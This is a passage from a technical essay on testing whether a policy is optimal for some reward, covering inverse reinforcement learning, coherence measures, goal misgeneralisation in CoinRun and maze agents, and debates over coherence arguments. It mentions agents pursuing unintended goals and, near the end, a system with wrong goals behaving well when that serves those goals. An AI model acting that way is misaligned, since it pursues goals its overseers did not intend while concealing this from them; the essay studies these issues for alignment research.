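where $J^\pi$ is the policy's expected return from the start and $J^*$ is the highest possible one. The feasible reward set contains exactly the rewards for which this is 0. For example, suppose someone who could have a muffin, a cake or soup chooses the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a (non)compatibility of 0.01. A reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a (non)compatibility of 1. Neither belongs to the feasible set, although the first is almost right.

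If the person is known to be imperfect, with a loss between $L$ and $U$, the definition uses the distance from $\bar C(r)$ to that interval. For example, if $L = 0.2$ and $U = 0.5$, a reward under which the person loses only 0.05 is 0.15 away from the interval.

This measure scores a policy and a reward together. We can't turn it into a score for the policy alone by choosing the most compatible reward, because a constant reward gives every policy a (non)compatibility of 0.

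### Testing several imperfect policies together

We can also test whether a single reward explains several policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers one optimal policy and several others, each with a known limit on how much it may lose. In the formula for the feasible set, $A(s,a)$ is the loss from an action that the optimal policy doesn't take. For each additional policy, the expected discounted sum of these losses along its runs must stay within its limit. For instance, if "swap" is optimal and "stay" may lose at most 0.2 from either state, then $A$ is at most 0.1 in each state, because "stay" incurs the loss at every step and the discounts add up to 2. An additional policy narrows the set only if it takes actions that the optimal policy doesn't take.

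None of the policies has to be optimal in Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Policy $k$ may lose up to $\epsilon_k$. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states. A reward is feasible if some function $v$ satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

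$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

The second line makes $v$ at least as high as the optimal value function. The left-hand side of the first line is therefore at least the policy's true loss, and equals it if $v$ is the optimal value function. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of $\epsilon_k$. All the conditions are linear. We can test for rewards that depend only on the state by adding the equations $r(s,a) = r(s,b)$.

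A constant reward still passes the test. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that maximises the gap between the policies' average return and that of a poor baseline, such as a random policy. A maximum gap of 0 identifies trivial cases. With a random starting state, "swap" spends half its discounted time in each state, as a coin-toss policy does, so its gap is 0 for every reward that depends only on the state. "Always go to 1" spends 75% of its discounted time in state 1, so its gap is positive when state 1 has the higher reward.

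Each new policy can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if $\epsilon$ for the new policy is less than the share of time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs the earlier policies visited. For example, if this share is 20% and the earlier policies visited 10 pairs, the set shrinks if $\epsilon$ is below 0.02.

One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals as shortcuts. Each policy accounted for only one portal. The best route lost 0.389 under the reward recovered from one policy and 0.043 under the reward recovered from all 20. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method that fits a reward to the combined data, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

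A similar test used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. These results depend on limits that are not too strict, because underestimating how much a policy loses may cause the program to exclude the true reward.

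### Testing policies that randomise

A stochastic policy can pass the ordinary test only if all the actions it might take in a state tie for the highest value, including any it takes just 0.1% of the time. Testing only the most probable action in each state avoids this requirement but discards the action probabilities.

The soft Bellman equation makes use of them. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ and a state-only reward, the reward cancels between two actions in the same state, which leaves

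$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,b)\big]\,V(s').$$

These are linear equations in $V$. The policy passes if they have a solution, and the error of the best approximate solution can serve as a score. We don't need to know $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, because changing either only rescales $V$.

For the policy that swaps with probability 0.9, the log odds of swapping are 2.197 in both states. The equation requires $V(1)$ to be higher than $V(0)$ in state 0 and lower in state 1, so it has no solution. The certificate for "swap" also shows this, because with weights (1, 1) the differences between the lotteries cancel, but the log odds add up to 4.394 instead of 0. In this environment, a policy that gives every action positive probability passes the test only if it goes to state 1 with the same probability from both states.

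### Testing from samples

Often we have only recordings of a policy's behaviour. The Gradient describes Ng and Russell's method for this case. The method defines the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as a car's average speed, and searches for weights under which the recorded behaviour earns more reward than every other policy on a list. It then computes the best policy for those weights. If that policy earns more than the recorded behaviour, the recorded behaviour is not optimal for the current reward. The method adds the new policy to the list and repeats the search.

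To determine exactly which rewards fit, we may need to observe the policy in every state. *Reward Compatibility* proves this with a one-step environment that has $S$ possible starting states. In every state, action $a_1$ earns the same reward $\theta$, between −1 and 1, and $a_2$ earns 0. If the policy always takes $a_1$, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes $a_2$ in one state and $a_1$ in the others, only $\theta = 0$ fits, so someone who hasn't observed that one state will get the wrong set of rewards.

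The loss is much easier to estimate. If all starting states are equally likely and $\theta$ is positive, the exception costs the policy only $\theta/S$. Suppose we know the transitions, a run has $H$ steps and every reward is between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average,

$$\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

runs are enough to estimate the loss under one fixed reward to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For $H = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 3,000 runs, however many states there are. Testing 1,000 rewards on the same data takes about 8,500.

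If we don't know the transitions, we also have to estimate the best possible return. The algorithm in *Reward Compatibility*, CATY-IRL, does this by exploring the environment. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, with $S$ states and $A$ actions it needs at most

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S + \log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

exploratory runs to handle every possible reward at once. If rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, the bound becomes $\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}(d + \log\frac1\delta)$ and no longer depends on the number of states. The algorithm accepts a reward if its estimated loss is below a threshold, so it may misclassify rewards whose true loss is within $\epsilon$ of that threshold.

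Komanduru and Honorio give a bound for finding a state-only reward from estimated transitions. Let $\beta$ be the smallest margin in Ng and Russell's inequalities under a suitable reward whose absolute values add up to 1. If each action has at most $d$ possible next states and the process can reach every state from the start in one step with probability at least $\alpha$, it is enough to have

$$\frac{64}{\alpha\beta^2}\left(\frac{(d-1)\gamma + 1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2 \log\frac{4nk}{\delta}$$

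samples. For "always go to 1", with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 11,800 samples at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 74 billion at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is far too cautious here. If we knew that the transitions were deterministic, we would need to see each action only once in each state.

In practice, we don't know $\beta$ beforehand, but we can check the result afterward. Suppose the program finds a reward $R$ for which every estimated margin is at least 1, and each coefficient in the estimated inequalities is off by at most $\epsilon$. Then every true margin is at least $1 - \epsilon \lVert R \rVert_1$, where $\lVert R \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. If this bound is positive, the policy is optimal for $R$ in the true environment.

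Komanduru and Honorio point out that no finite number of samples is enough when zero lies exactly on the boundary of $C$. Exact cancellation in the interior can be just as sensitive to sampling error. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, suppose the even chance of $y$ or $z$ is estimated as 51% for $y$ and 49% for $z$. The values 1 for $x$, 0.99 for $y$ and 0 for $z$ then make both margins slightly positive, so the inconsistent policy passes.

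### When some transitions remain unknown

Wentworth's comment also suggested asking whether there are any transition probabilities that would make a value function satisfy the Bellman equation. With no immediate payoff and no other restrictions, the answer is always yes, because the equation would be $V(s) = V(s)$ if every action left the state unchanged.

The question becomes more useful if we know which next states each action can lead to. An action's expected next-state value can then be anything from the lowest to the highest value among those states. Suppose that one action leads to states with values 2 or 6 and another to states with values 3 or 4. The higher of the two expected values must be from 3 to 6, so any $V(s)$ in that range can satisfy the equation.

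A policy's choice can be optimal if the best state it could lead to is worth at least as much as the worst state each alternative could lead to. If either action in the two-state example could lead to either state with unknown probabilities, "swap" would pass with $V = (0,1)$, because the action it uses to leave state 1 might usually keep it there.

Recordings can leave such gaps no matter how long they are. *Reward Compatibility* gives an example in which the recorded policy always takes $a_1$, which leads to a state with reward 0. Nobody has tried $a_2$, which might lead to the same state or to one with reward 1. The policy's loss is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and more recordings of the same policy can't show which case is true.

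The paper therefore defines a best and a worst (non)compatibility, which are the lowest and highest losses over all transition rules that agree with the data. Here they are 0 and 1. A best value of 0 means the policy could be optimal for the given reward, and a worst value of 0 means it must be. The number of recordings needed to estimate these values grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest situation the recorded policy visits.

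### Comparing policies with random ones

The coherence measure of Xu, Ngo and Soto takes a statistical approach. If we draw the reward for each transition independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the coherence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

Coherence can be calculated exactly in the two-state example. With $\gamma = 0.5$, "swap" is optimal if $R(0,0) \le \tfrac13(2R(0,1) + R(1,0))$ and $R(1,1) \le \tfrac13(R(0,1) + 2R(1,0))$. Integrating over the random rewards gives a probability of 31/108, or about 0.287. A random policy is "swap" with probability 1/4, so the coherence of "swap" is 1.15. The table compares this with the result when the reward depends only on the state.

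| Policy | States where it stays put | Coherence, reward on state and action | Coherence, state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Always go to 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Stay | 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |

When rewards depend on actions, "swap" is exactly as coherent as "always go to 1". When rewards depend only on the state, the measure agrees with the linear program, because "stay" and "swap" need exact ties, which a random reward produces with probability 0.

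In larger environments, we can't count how often each policy comes up because there are too many policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, more than a million. Xu and colleagues instead mix equal numbers of policies that are optimal for random rewards and policies chosen at random, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier correctly gives a policy a probability $p$ of having come from a random reward, Bayes' theorem implies that its coherence is $p/(1-p)$. For example, $p = 0.8$ means a coherence of 4.

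They tried this on about 10,000 random deterministic environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had an action that kept the agent there. To favour simple rewards, they gave a random number of transitions a non-zero reward and set the rest to 0. They computed an optimal policy for half the environments and drew a random policy for the other half. The classifiers were a logistic regression and a small three-layer neural network, and neither was given the rewards.

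The number of self-loops a policy takes was the best predictor, followed by the number of available transitions along its path and then the number of steps before it enters a loop. Xu and colleagues had suggested that optimal policies might avoid self-loops, since leaving a state lets a policy reach better ones. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

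A classifier that uses only such features gives the same score to all policies that share them, so it measures how much a policy resembles typical optimal policies. It can't show whether the policy's choices contradict one another. The classifiers also couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition.

A commenter proposed using the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which indicate how quickly the process settles down. The absolute values of their real parts add up to 1 for the two policies that always go to the same state, and 2 for "stay" and "swap". A lower total is only a rough sign of coherence, because a policy that takes an unnecessary detour to its final state would also score 1.

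### What prevents a test on large models

The linear program needs one variable for each state. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many states to list. Kim and colleagues instead represent the rewards and values with neural networks and penalise violations of the constraints. But training may fail to find a suitable value function even when one exists, and a policy that is consistent on the sampled states may still be inconsistent on others.

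Inconsistency is easier to prove than consistency, because a certificate of inconsistency may involve only a few states. For example, if the model makes opposite choices in two situations with the same two possible outcomes, those situations form a certificate, and the tester doesn't need to check any other state. This proves only that any value function that fits the policy must give those two outcomes equal value. To show that no non-trivial value function fits, the tester would need certificates that together cover every choice the model makes.

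The transitions are also uncertain. When a model only writes text, each token has a known effect, but when it uses a computer or talks to people, nobody knows the probability of every possible response. The test also requires information about the actions the model rejects, and recordings of its behaviour contain little of it.

Finally, the result depends on which situations count as the same state, as it did for the yes-or-no answers earlier, and researchers have no agreed way to decide this.

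## What does passing or failing the test say about what a policy optimises?

A pass shows that the policy is optimal for at least one non-trivial reward in the class we tested, but not that anything inside the policy represents this reward or works toward it. A failure shows that no non-trivial reward in that class makes the policy optimal. The policy may still pursue a goal outside the class, or pursue one inside it and make mistakes.

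### Being optimal and optimising

Two different programs can follow the policy "always go to 1" in the two-state example. One is a lookup table that lists action 1 for both states. The other stores the transition rule and the reward, solves the Bellman optimality equation at every step and takes the best action. The consistency tests use only the policy and the environment, so both programs get the same result on each test.

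The planner and the table behave differently once the environment changes. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions, so that action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 leads to state 0, and we give the planner the new transition rule. The planner switches to action 0 and still reaches state 1, while the table keeps selecting action 1, which now leads to state 0.

A larger table could copy the planner here too, with separate entries for each transition rule. Two states and two actions allow $2^4 = 16$ deterministic rules, so 32 entries would be enough, one for each state under each rule. With 10 states and 4 actions there are $10^{40}$ rules, too many to store, so a program that acts optimally under all of them must compute its choices. Good behaviour in many unfamiliar environments is therefore evidence of something like planning, but a pass in one environment is very weak evidence.

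The training reward also need not be what the trained policy pursues. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward changes a policy during training by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. A policy can therefore collect a lot of reward without representing reward or aiming at it, as the lookup table does. The argument doesn't rule out a policy that does aim at reward. Such a policy would also do well in training and might behave identically there.

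### Rewards that an optimal policy cannot tell apart

Skalse and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward leave a policy the same. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

The best-known change is potential shaping. We choose any function $\Phi$ of the state (it must be 0 in terminal states) and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

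This lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best actions stay the best. In the two-state example, let $\Phi(0) = -4$ and $\Phi(1) = 0$. The reward in state 0 becomes 2 for staying and 4 for leaving. In state 1 it becomes 1 for staying and −1 for leaving. "Always go to 1" is still the only optimal policy, but now $V(0) = 5$ and $V(1) = 2$. The policy always goes to the state with the lower value, so we can't infer from its choices which state has the higher value.

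A second change moves reward between the possible results of a random action. If an action leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, replacing rewards of 1 and 1 with 100 and −98 keeps the average at 1, so no action value changes. The reward for a transition that never happens can be any number.

The broadest class contains every change to the reward that keeps the same best actions in each state, so these changes can produce any reward in the feasible reward set that makes every other action strictly worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that gives every best action some probability determines the reward only up to these changes.

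We can learn more about what a policy optimises when it randomises by design. If the policy is soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational and we know the weight $\alpha$ or $\beta$, only the first two kinds of change remain.

### When we do not know how well the policy plans

These results assume that we know how the policy turns a reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It concerns people, who systematically deviate from optimal choice, so an observer has to infer both the reward and the planner, which can be any function that takes a reward and returns a policy.

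Without further assumptions, every reward fits every policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever the reward is. For "swap", these three combinations all fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Returns "swap" for every reward | 0 everywhere |
| Maximises the immediate reward | 1 for moving, 0 for staying |
| Minimises the immediate reward | −1 for moving, 0 for staying |

The first planner is a lookup table.

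The simplest combination of planner and reward isn't necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a combination's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running a combination's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can build each of the three combinations in the table from the policy, so these are about as simple as possible. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases will probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal well from one who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible.

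Acting on a wrong guess about the reward can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. To see why, take the reward $R$ under which the returns of the best and worst policies differ most. The assistant's loss under $R$ is how far its return falls below the best, and its loss under $-R$ is how far its return under $R$ is above the worst. These two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, which is the largest possible loss, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

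The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language, though an odd one, in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that they can't infer from behaviour alone. The Bellman optimality equation contains one such assumption, that the policy plans perfectly.

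### Several environments and several discounts

If one reward has to explain a policy's behaviour in several environments, fewer rewards fit. Take the lookup table that always takes action 1. In the original environment it always goes to state 1, so a non-trivial state-only reward fits only if $R(1) > R(0)$. With the actions exchanged it always goes to state 0, which requires $R(0) > R(1)$. The table passes in each environment separately, but only a constant reward fits both. The planner goes to state 1 in both environments, so $R(1) > R(0)$ fits it throughout. (If the reward may depend on the action, the table passes in both environments too, with a reward of 1 for action 1.)

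Two environments can even be enough to determine the reward. Suppose that a policy is soft-optimal in both of them for the same reward on states and actions, and that we know $\alpha$. In one environment, two rewards that fit can differ by $U(s) - \gamma U(s')$ for any function $U$, where $s'$ is the next state. The same difference must also have this form in the other environment, with some function $W$. Since action $a$ leads to state $a$ in the first environment and to state $1-a$ in the second,

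$$U(s) - \gamma\,U(a) = W(s) - \gamma\,W(1-a) \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Comparing the two states for the same action gives $U(1) - U(0) = W(1) - W(0)$. Comparing the two actions in the same state gives $U(1) - U(0) = W(0) - W(1)$. Together, these equations imply that $U$ and $W$ are constant, so we know the reward up to an added constant.

If the reward may also depend on the next state, testing with new transitions can't rule out potential shaping, because shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Testing with a new discount factor can, because the shaping terms no longer cancel. One way to change the discount factor is to let the process end at random, since a 10% chance of ending after each step has the same effect as $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose an agent can take a payment of 1 now or a payment of $x$ one step later. If it waits when the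 chance of ending is 10% but takes the first payment when the chance is 50%, then $x$ must be between 1.11 and 2. If it does the opposite, $x$ would have to be both below 1.11 and above 2, which is impossible.

Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't help determine what a policy optimises if the planner is unknown, since a perfect minimiser of $-R$ acts like a perfect maximiser of $R$ in all of them.

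A reward inferred in one environment can also be useless in another. Suppose an action always leads to $x$ in the first environment and always to $y$ in the second. The action's reward for reaching $y$ had no effect on behaviour in the first environment, so its inferred value is arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the next state, the expected reward in the new environment can be any number wherever the transitions differ.

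### A trained policy in new levels

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. In levels with the coin in a random place, they generally ignored it and went to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to use them for a different goal.

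In the training levels, the same policies are optimal whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end, so testing the policy against the training reward in those levels could not have revealed the problem. In the new levels, the policy does badly on the coin reward but well on the reward for reaching the end.

Only the second reward fits everywhere if the reward has to treat all levels alike. Otherwise, a reward that depends only on the state could favour the coin in the training levels and the end of the level in all others, because the state includes the coin's position and levels with different coin positions never lead to one another. To exclude such rewards, we have to define the reward using features that the levels share, such as the distance to the coin.

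Goals other than "reach the end" also fit the agents' behaviour. In training, the coin was next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. This fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when the training levels were more varied, even if the coin was in a random place in just 2% of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalised correctly after further learning in the new levels, without receiving reward information there.

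Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small amount of variety may not be enough. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal there is also optimal for the right one. Training in such levels never discourages the wrong goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels distinguish the two goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce such a policy, which can do very badly if most levels after training distinguish the two goals.

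One experiment used a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mice went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and placing it elsewhere in 1% of the training levels was enough to stop the mice from going to the dish instead.

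Their alternative is to judge a policy by its worst level instead of its average. An adversary keeps choosing the levels in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. In theory, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best on this measure loses at most $\epsilon$ under any mixture of levels. In their experiments, every version of the method produced policies that went for the cheese in the first task when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which was given the best possible return for each level, was robust in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 0.001%. When it had to estimate that return, it did worse than standard training in the third task, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests.

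### One set of values across many environments

If a trained policy's choices in new situations contradicted one another, it would make little sense to ask which goal it had learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for such contradictions in 108 agents. They used PPO to train each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Afterward, they placed pairs of objects in new mazes, testing each of 276 pairs 100 times, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

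For each agent, they gave each of the 24 objects a score, with the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ depending only on the difference between the two scores. If an agent's choices formed cycles like the one with the cookie, the carrot and the pizza, no scores could fit them well. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So the agents were approximately consistent, although nothing in their training required it.

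The scores didn't match the most recent training goal. Agents still valued features from the first round when these played no part in the second, and already valuing one feature made it harder for them to learn to value another.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. Further training on a red ring starts from a total of 2, so it adds 1 to "red" and 1 to "ring". The values are now 3 for "red", 2 for "cross" and 1 for "ring". The red cross is worth 5 and the red ring 4, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it was trained on last.

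The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained for one round, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained for two rounds better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than the example suggests. They used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

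Which features matter can differ between setups. Brown and Young's agents usually responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more in that setup.

### What a failure leaves open

A policy that fails the test for state-only or final-outcome rewards may still have goals of another kind. Suppose an agent can end the day paid or unpaid. It does honest work for pay when that is available, but stays unpaid when it could get paid only by lying. The agent has chosen each outcome over the other, so a reward based only on the final outcome fits its behaviour only if being paid and being unpaid are worth the same. A reward for being paid, combined with a larger penalty for lying, also fits.

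A policy may also fail the test because it pursues a goal of the tested kind badly. For example, "swap" fits a reward for state 1 if we assume the agent chooses the best action in state 0 and the worst in state 1. That assumption is far-fetched, but less extreme mistakes can also make a policy fail.

A policy that fails the test can still be harmful. A program that keeps encrypting a hospital's files and then decrypting them again has the same structure as "swap". No non-trivial state-only reward fits it, but the hospital can't read its files half the time. Failing for one particular reward can even be a warning. The CoinRun agents failed for the coin while competently doing something else. Langosco and colleagues argue that such agents may be more dangerous than incompetent ones, because they can use their abilities to reach much worse states.

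### The dispute over coherence

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to become coherent, meaning they will act as if they maximise the expected value of some utility function. The usual reason is that incoherent agents lose things they want. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person will pay a little each time to swap their fruit for one they prefer, and end up with the original fruit and less money.

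Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose argument AI Impacts summarises, objects that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history highest. For example, an agent that only twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that ranks its twitching first. Coherence therefore doesn't imply that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

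Wentworth replies that a utility function over whole histories amounts to a free reward, and that the condition does rule out some policies when only a distant outcome counts, as in the toy coherence theorem. This answers the claim that coherence excludes nothing, but it gives no reason to expect an advanced system to care only about distant outcomes. The agent that refuses to lie shows how a system might care about both its future and its conduct.

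A separate objection is that the theorems people cite don't show that incoherent agents lose anything. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves only that preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Arguments like the one about fruit do show losses, but they depend on further assumptions. One of the four axioms, completeness, requires an agent faced with any two options to prefer one or be exactly indifferent. An agent might instead find two options so different that it has no preference between them, even when one is slightly improved.

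Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to a slightly worse version, $A^-$, but has no preference between $B$ and either of them. It could lose by exchanging $A$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A^-$. It can avoid this with a simple rule, which is never to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Now suppose that it makes these choices:

- It turns down $A$ for $B$, and then keeps $B$ when someone offers it $A^-$.
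- In a separate situation, where $A$ was never available, it chooses $A^-$ over $B$.
- When it can have $A$ or $A^-$, it chooses $A$.

The agent never ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. But a reward that depends only on the final outcome fits these choices only if $B$ is worth at least as much as $A$, $A^-$ at least as much as $B$, and $A$ at least as much as $A^-$. All three must then be worth the same, so if there are no other outcomes, the agent fails the test even though nobody can exploit it.

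This objection doesn't affect Wentworth's theorem, which is about whether a policy is optimal, not whether it can be exploited. The prediction that advanced AI will become coherent is harder to defend. AI Impacts suggests the weaker claim that the chance of avoidable losses puts some pressure on an agent to become more coherent. This pressure has an effect only if the agent can notice the inconsistency, can change its own preferences, and stands to lose enough to care. AI Impacts adds that an agent achieves less if it sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it, so more coherent agents will probably look more goal-directed too. It leaves open how strong the pressure is. Brown and Young's agents became fairly consistent without anyone exploiting them, so consistency may also come from the way networks generalise.

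### Measuring more than a pass or a failure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Roughly, it is how much better we predict a policy's actions by assuming the policy is soft-optimal for some utility function than by assuming it is random. To avoid trivial fits, we can define the utility function only over states, leaving out the system's own actions.

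In the two-state example, a soft-optimal policy with a state-only utility function goes to state 1 with the same probability from both states. That probability can be as close to 1 as we like, compared with 1/2 for a random policy, so the score for "always go to 1" approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per step. "Swap" goes to each state half the time, so no soft-optimal policy of this kind predicts it better than chance, and it scores 0. A policy that goes to state 1 with probability 0.9 from both states scores 0.37. If the utility function could depend on actions, "swap" would also score 0.69.

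Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path through a grid. In the first, an agent is heading for some square, and the path's probability is averaged over all possible squares. In the second, a "device" is following an arbitrary policy, and the probability is averaged over policies. A single goal can explain a long path, whereas an arbitrary policy involves a separate choice for every square, so the comparison favours the agent explanation if some goal fits the path reasonably well. In the table, a lower number means that the path is more probable under that explanation.

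| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after a change of starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The method classifies the misgeneralising policy as an agent with the wrong goal and the stuck policy as one without a goal. But it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments get larger.

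Both measures use only behaviour, so they can't distinguish the lookup table from the planner. Inverse reinforcement learning on language models has the same limit. For instance, the scores Kim and colleagues recovered from five demonstrators describe which answers the demonstrators favoured, but not how they chose those answers.

### Looking inside the network

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons to examine a network's internal representations as well as its behaviour. A system may have the right goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and a system with the wrong goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. The researchers therefore combine behavioural tests with probes, which are small models that extract information from a network's internal states. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to apply their measure to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

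Finding something that looks like a value function in a network isn't enough to tell what the policy pursues. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the PPO critic's values for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had not learned the coin's value, which matches the policy's failure to learn to pursue it.

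The policy and the critic had learned different things. In the levels where agents could pass through the wall, the critic's value was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The policy carried on to the right every time, toward states to which the critic assigned lower values. A policy that followed the critic's values would have stopped just left of the wall or come back. To find out whether a value-like quantity guides a policy, researchers would have to change that quantity inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes.
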